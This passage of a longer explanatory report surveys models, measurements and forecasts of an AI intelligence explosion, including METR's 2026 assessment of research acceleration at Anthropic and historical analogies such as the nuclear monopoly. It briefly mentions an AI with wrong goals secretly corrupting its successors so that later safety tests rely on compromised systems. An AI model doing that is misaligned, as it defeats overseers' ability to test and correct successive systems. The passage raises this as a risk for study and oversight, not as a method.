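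Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity becomes the usual case. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, by contrast, every value of r above 1 leads to a singularity.

Accelerating progress in AI therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. If a measure of AI ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in this way, it would never reach a singularity, although under the economic models such a rise would be a sign of one. Shrinking doubling times aren't proof either, because each round of improvement may achieve more while taking as long as before. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

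Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite ability. His result matters mainly because it highlights the generation time, which companies can measure.

### Where the growth would end

Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking at some point, perhaps long before ability reaches its own limit. In one short feedback loop, an AI could rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, within seconds. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out unless the underlying model also improved. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

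Ord thinks that if each round multiplies ability by a constant factor, the explosion could pass through several phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, it slows and levels off.

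AI ability might level off well below the best possible intelligence because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Hutter thinks physics probably rules out a true singularity and that engineering problems could stop the process much earlier. But he also thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the world could still change almost beyond recognition.

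The transition could still be fast. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Estimates of a software-driven explosion

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was an early formal model of takeoff that covered better chips, rising investment and the gradual automation of research. Davidson's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of people's jobs and AI that could do all of them. He made this estimate before AI agents wrote most of the leading companies' code, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

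Davidson later examined what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research, if the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Any intelligence explosion would then have to come from software alone, including better algorithms, data and training methods. It could be especially fast because developers can use better software almost immediately, without waiting for factories to make better chips.

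Daniel Eth and Davidson explain the mechanism with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and just over 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series would fit into eight months.

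Progress accelerates if each doubling of software needs less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. In the earlier model, these returns equal λ/β. Ord's exponent r is a different quantity, but both pass 1 when λ = β.

Researchers can estimate these returns from the progress human researchers have already made. The research group Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data. After allowing for new capabilities and improvements made after training, Eth and Davidson guess that the returns for AI software are between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion.

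Software progress could be fast even if it fizzled. If software doubled in the first month and the returns were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in slightly under a year.

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Their simulations draw on these assumptions:

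| Assumption | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The middle value for the returns depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, raise it to about 4 to account for better capabilities and later refinements, and then lower it to 1.2 because hardware is fixed and easy ideas run out. Their estimate of the room for improvement is even more speculative. It starts from the idea that a person learns with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train the first AI of this kind, and then adds guesses about how far AI could improve on human learning.

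They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten years' worth. They think thirty years' worth is out of reach without a radical change in how AI works. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, from ChatGPT.

Most of the speed in their middle case comes from the initial jump. They treat computing power as a second input to research, which weakens the effect of extra labour, so Ord's exponent is only about 1.05. But an eightfold speed-up in software progress, even if it only held steady for a year, would deliver eight years of software progress in that time. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, that equals four years of overall AI progress. A fast transition therefore has stronger support than one that keeps accelerating.

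Estimates from 2026 have not settled whether progress would accelerate. Eth and Davidson co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with others including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper cites central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns in three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

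Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. Progress accelerates without extra inputs if the product of three numbers is above 1:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

They estimate the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, using an index of AI ability compiled by Epoch. The second must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since AI coding agents appeared, which is less than needed, but they see evidence that this figure is rising. They made this calculation two months before METR estimated that the pace of progress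 at Anthropic had doubled. Like Chan and colleagues, they think that AI has not yet passed the threshold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that most models assume many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates AI's efficiency from its capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

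The returns for capability are probably above 1. Tadepalli's main estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges include values below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only sample from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, with lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, but existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

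### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a software-driven explosion would have only a fixed amount of it. The historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If much of the progress came from running more experiments, millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve far less than those estimates imply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

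Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight:

research effort = labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

When each researcher thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only about 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Together, the two changes provide 900 times as much labour and make progress about 15 times as fast.

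But the formula partly assumes an answer to the objection, because in it, extra labour can raise research effort without limit, however few chips there are. If researchers and experiments are instead strict complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully in use.

Eth and Davidson offer several replies:

- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips.
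- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
- AI researchers could design better experiments, catch errors before running them and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
- Research could shift towards methods that need fewer large experiments, such as better prompts and scaffolds.

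The first reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs keep growing as software improves. Chan and colleagues note that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion would be impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grew in proportion to the largest runs. But Davidson and Houlden point out that software has improved in recent years even though companies could not run more experiments of that size, since the biggest models grew along with the supply of chips.

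The second reply has a precedent, but predicting how a chosen design will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new design will work best at that scale. The third and fourth are plausible but mostly untested. One attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments used changes in their relative prices, and its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI ones.

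Training time is a separate bottleneck. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a new generation can't arrive every week unless training becomes much faster or developers can improve a finished model without retraining it. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better system. When Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off, their estimated chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The reply holds as long as training can keep getting shorter, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. Even if that minimum were three months, the transition could still take only a few years.

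### One explosion or many successors

If a new generation of AI arrives every three months, a two-year intelligence explosion contains eight successor systems, even though it looks like a single event on a graph. Before each one, developers or governments could test the latest AI and decide whether to let it help build the next.

How useful these occasions are depends on how far apart the systems are in ability. If ability grows a thousandfold over two years in eight equal rounds, each system is about 2.4 times as able as the last. With twenty-four monthly rounds, each would be about a third more able than the last. Quicker rounds make each new system more like those people have already tested, but leave less time to examine it, only a month in this case.

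Equal steps are also a favourable assumption. In the example with r = 1.2 and three-month rounds, the first round raises ability by 25% and the twentieth doubles it. The later systems, which are probably the most dangerous, therefore differ most from their predecessors. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

The eight occasions may not be independent either. Ord notes that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. If nobody noticed, later tests would rely on compromised systems, and the decisive failure could have come in the second round.

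The transition could also happen at different times in different fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from broad abilities that matter to the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without similar progress in the broad ones, for example because data about other kinds of work was scarce. Even within AI research, rapid progress might come in spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost $50 each, and AI cuts the cost of one by 99%. The total cost falls only from $100 to $50.50, and further progress depends on improving the other process.

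Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times. Governments could then estimate how many successors to expect in a year, and how long an inspection could take without delaying the next successor.

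## What measurements and forecasts say about the speed

Outsiders can rarely observe how fast an AI company is improving its own systems. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that public knowledge of automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It judged that the existing evidence, including benchmark scores, was not enough to forecast where the automation was heading, and warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Better evidence appeared later that year, mainly because Anthropic let outside evaluators study its internal records.

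### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic from the inside, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team neither asked for nor received access to try them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

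Most of the team agreed on an estimate of about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

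The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as about 17 months did before, instead of 24. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide.

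Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models make it hard to maintain that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a single jump, with progress at the old pace before and after it. One can argue this from the released models alone, but he notes that adding the latest unreleased model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. After a single jump, Anthropic would stay a fixed number of months ahead of its old trend, but if the trend has become steeper, its lead grows every month.

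METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is less certain than its estimate of the acceleration itself. The evaluators were confident that computing power for training had not been growing faster, which rules out one rival explanation. But they thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Most of AI's contribution so far comes from helping people in this way. AI cannot yet, on its own, contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

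According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on a question the mathematical models leave open, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

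Public statements can also lag behind what a company knows. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

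According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The central estimate of the speed-up is two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The policy also applies if the company only expects such a speed-up. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold, while Cotra interpreted METR's report as showing that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not the progress it had seen so far.

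### How much faster researchers work

Doubling a company's overall progress requires speeding up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the difference in three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from more computing power and from better software. Suppose each adds one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach four while computing power still adds one, software has to add three, so it must improve three times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.
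2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each later gain then takes more work. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that researchers must now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

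She compares this to researchers who experience ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they couldn't divide the work perfectly.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and their agreement with Cotra's estimate may be a coincidence, because other people convert between labour speed and overall progress very differently. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that speeding up labour about five times would double overall progress, whereas Anthropic's estimate implied that it would take a speedup of about forty times. If staff really were 12 times as fast, overall progress would have more than doubled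 by Redwood's conversion but fallen well short of doubling by Anthropic's.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and previous research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

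Controlled trials avoid this problem but have become hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20% in METR's first trial, in early 2025. METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, but no longer trusts the results. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people whom AI helped most. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. The early 2025 result is too old to be a guide to current AI, and nobody has an equally clean measurement to replace it.

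### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring the share of AI research that AI performs. The company uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

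*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. An error shared by both models would therefore affect the whole index.

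A rise from 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate how abrupt the underlying change was. A task counts as led by AI only once it passes a certain level. If many tasks are just below that level, a small improvement in AI can move them all past it within a few months.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Researchers presumably found the agents useful, but spending seven times as much doesn't mean they made seven times as much progress.

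A high share of automated work can also bring a modest speed-up if the remaining work is slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the whole job would go five times as fast. Raising the share to 90% would make it ten times as fast, so automating the last few tasks could add more speed than automating all the earlier ones.

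### Whether AI chooses good experiments

As AI takes over the coding, progress depends more on deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this ability on eight open-ended tasks typical of leading AI research. The tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so being a better programmer gives a model no advantage. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

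Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. An AI that reaches an expert's score with half as much computing power for experiments counts as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The leading models' figure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores on the same tasks have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends are possible if an expert gains little from extra experiments late in a task, because the expert would then need much more computing power to match a slightly higher score. The faster trend matters more if companies mainly lack computing power for experiments, but the slower one may be the better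 guide if they need results that no amount of today's experimenting would produce.

TasteVal also gives the AI a research problem, and two other tests suggest that AI is worse at choosing a problem than at working on one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched human research communities on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. The test is imperfect because a good idea that nobody pursued that year earns no credit.

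*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among human researchers. The test has only 92 pairs, and developers have released better models since, but the gap matters for how well the transition would go because AI could speed up capabilities research, where test scores give quick feedback, well before it could speed up safety research.

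### Mathematics as a small-scale transition

In mathematics, AI has already gone from far below human ability to beyond it at some kinds of work. Patel lists the stages:

| Date | What AI could do |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved hardly any problems from a high-school competition |
| 2025 | Won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
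| Early 2026 | Solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though some may have had little attention or a similar solution in print |
| Autumn 2026 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven math questions, each with a million-dollar prize. The one in the table concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

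This transition came as a series of steps, months or a year apart. Someone who looked only in 2023 and again in late 2026 would see one huge leap, but mathematicians who followed the field could see each stage and had time to respond. The list doesn't show whether progress accelerated, because the stages have no common scale. Nobody knows how the gap in difficulty between an Olympiad medal and an Erdős problem compares with the gap between an Erdős problem and Navier–Stokes. Steady progress could have passed several milestones in 2026 if they were close together in difficulty.

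A list of successes also leaves out the failures. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In October 2026, it published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. That is an extraordinary number of results for one release, but the model made no reported progress on most of the problems.

AI has made the least progress at asking questions and building theories. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can pose powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and inventing group theory helped them do that more than settling many separate conjectures did. AI companies mainly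 want methods that work, and can find them by trying new combinations of known ideas.

Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its main ingredient, attention, before the 2017 paper on transformers, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the design two years earlier. A persistent AI with a wide knowledge of the literature might have combined the existing ideas sooner.

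The comparison is weakened by the fact that answers are often harder to check in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but finding out whether a training method works in large models can take weeks and a great deal of computing power. AI might therefore advance more slowly in AI research even if it were equally good at generating ideas in both fields. The record in mathematics is good evidence of how quickly AI can pass human level at problems with easily checked answers, but weaker evidence about the research that would drive an intelligence explosion.

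### Forecasts before and after METR's assessment

In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published on AI, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly superhuman two years after reaching human level. The surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014 produced the same figure. The question was about the period after human-level AI, whenever it arrives, so rapid progress since 2023 doesn't refute the answer. But the respondents had almost no evidence about what happens when AI does much of AI research. Forecasters now have some, so the survey is best read as a record of what the field believed before that evidence was available.

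Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment when they revised their forecast in November 2026. They estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers, would arrive:

| What they extended or modelled | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| How much faster staff say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
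| Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| How much AI speeds up software research for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own detailed model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not fully independent. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and the last one depends directly on METR's estimate. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by much less than METR thinks, several of the dates move later. The methods also have faults that push in opposite directions. Extending the automation figures ignores any further speed-up from automation, which would make the date too late, while staff reports may be too optimistic, which would make it too early.

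The group's record is a reason for caution. In its previous forecast, published less than three months earlier, even the version with the most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7. That version was Daniel Kokotajlo's, and he gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The speed-up that the group now infers from METR's assessment is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of an intelligence explosion.

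When a measurement differs this much from a model's prediction, either could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, so a forecaster who had trusted the model could reasonably settle on a figure somewhat below METR's. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. To reach the February date, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress as much as METR's estimate implies. Such futures were rare in the original simulations, and they may be a poor guide to what comes next if the model failed because it left something out. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion. Their forecast became slower when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

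Other forecasters have shortened their estimates too. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence to follow by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He defines superintelligence as AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field, so a forecaster who required it to be far better might agree with him about the technology and still give a later date. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

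Mowshowitz changed his mind less. He thought outsiders should have expected an inside look to be alarming, because people at the companies had already been saying that their private information pointed to short timelines. By the averaging rule for coherent forecasts, outsiders should then have shortened their own forecasts in advance.

These forecasters are not independent of one another. Patel researched and wrote large parts of his essay with others, including Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Cotra received comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. All of them rely on METR's assessment of a single company. Their agreement shows that several well-informed people find the same evidence persuasive, which has some value, but it adds little to that evidence.

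### How AI could change faster than the world

The measurements so far concern AI systems and the companies that build them. In November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The weak results on choosing research problems fit their account. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it isn't evidence against their account.

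Even if AI passed human level within a year, its effects could take decades. Suppose a new kind of battery needs 20 years to get from the first idea into most cars. Scientists and engineers spend five of those years thinking and designing. The other fifteen go to watching how test cells age, building factories, satisfying regulators and waiting for drivers to replace their old cars. If AI did all the thinking and designing instantly, the battery would still take fifteen years, and progress would be only a third faster.

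AI companies face fewer of these delays. They can put better software to work without building a factory, and they are the first to use what they make. A company might therefore go through several generations of AI while a hospital is still deciding how to use the first. Kapoor and his co-authors could be right about hospitals and car makers even if Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research.

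It is harder to say whether much more capable AI could shorten the fifteen years as well. It might predict how a battery ages without waiting for it to happen, or design robots that build factories in weeks. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) offers a way to test this. It measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old pace, physical technology makes in each calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work of scientists. In the battery example, that number is about 1.3. If it turned out to be 50, AI would have found ways around most of the delays.

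Cotra thinks many other disagreements about AI stem from disagreement about this number. For example, slowing AI down is much more attractive if it gives people an extra year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. A delay is less useful if physical technology keeps improving at roughly its present pace.

Nobody can measure the speed of the transition yet, because AI cannot yet do all the work of scientists. Today's progress in physical technology is an unreliable clue, since ordinary progress in batteries or spacecraft is compatible both with no takeoff and with a very fast one that begins in software. It would be evidence mainly against the slower takeoff that Cotra describes, in which automated factories and chip production speed up noticeably before AI can do all of that work.

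## What earlier technological and historical transitions suggest

Nobody has lived through a transition to superintelligence, so historical comparisons have to come from other technologies or from politics and war. They can help us estimate how often a large change arrived as one event and how often a short lead gave someone lasting control.

### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

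AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and found 88 of ten years or more. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large, meaning at least a hundred years, and robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump.

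Even that third is probably too high for technology in general, because of how the cases were collected. AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the resulting set as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But it was only 11 to 13 years early on the curve that warships had been following, which steepened towards infinity. People who already expect AI progress to accelerate may likewise see no jump where others see a large one.

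A transition could be over within a few years without any jump of the kind AI Impacts found to be rare, so the rarity of such jumps is weaker evidence against a fast transition than it seems. Davidson and Houlden gave a chance of about 20% to AI making ten years' worth of progress in one year. Even if all of that progress came in a single new model, the jump would be nine years, which is too small for AI Impacts to count.

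Sudden jumps also don't reliably show which changes mattered most. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, also from 1858, sped up short messages by as much as more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but it failed after about a month. The Great Eastern lost money for years. Penicillin didn't cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling. The printing press didn't clearly cause a jump in the number of books, but it cut the time book production took to double from 104 years to 43.

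Some jumps come from steady progress that suddenly becomes usable. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly across without stopping. That happened in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, and AI Impacts counts it as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Similarly, AI that its developers see improving steadily could seem to arrive suddenly to an employer who has no use for it until it can do a whole job unaided.

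### The nuclear monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump that affected the balance of power. AI Impacts estimates that they put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend. Physicists had some warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and that fission was discovered in 1938. Even then, most scientists played down the possibility of a bomb.

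The jump in practical effects was also smaller than the jump in energy per weight. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons made destruction cheaper. Aschenbrenner notes that hundreds of bombers had already done similar damage to Tokyo with conventional bombs.

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up. That lead in the most powerful weapon yet built did not result in permanent American rule.

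It is unclear whether the United States could have used its early nuclear bombs to dominate the world. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggests that it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. These are amateur opinions about something no American government tried, but the reply is plausible for the first years, when the United States had few bombs.

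The hydrogen bomb came seven years after the Hiroshima bomb and was about a thousand times as powerful. The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly three years before that, so it had nuclear weapons to itself only while they were at their weakest. A company that reached human-level AI first could be in the same position if its rivals caught up before AI became strong enough to use against them.

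### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution eventually transformed living standards, but historians can't date it to any one invention or year. Aschenbrenner reproduces estimates by the economist Robin Hanson of how long the world economy took to double:

| Way of life | Began to dominate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Science and commerce | 1730 | 58 years |
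| Industry | 1903 | 15 years |

Growth became more than fifty times as fast, in two stages more than 170 years apart. The change was gradual for most people who lived through it. Historians still disagree about how much British workers had gained by the mid-nineteenth century.

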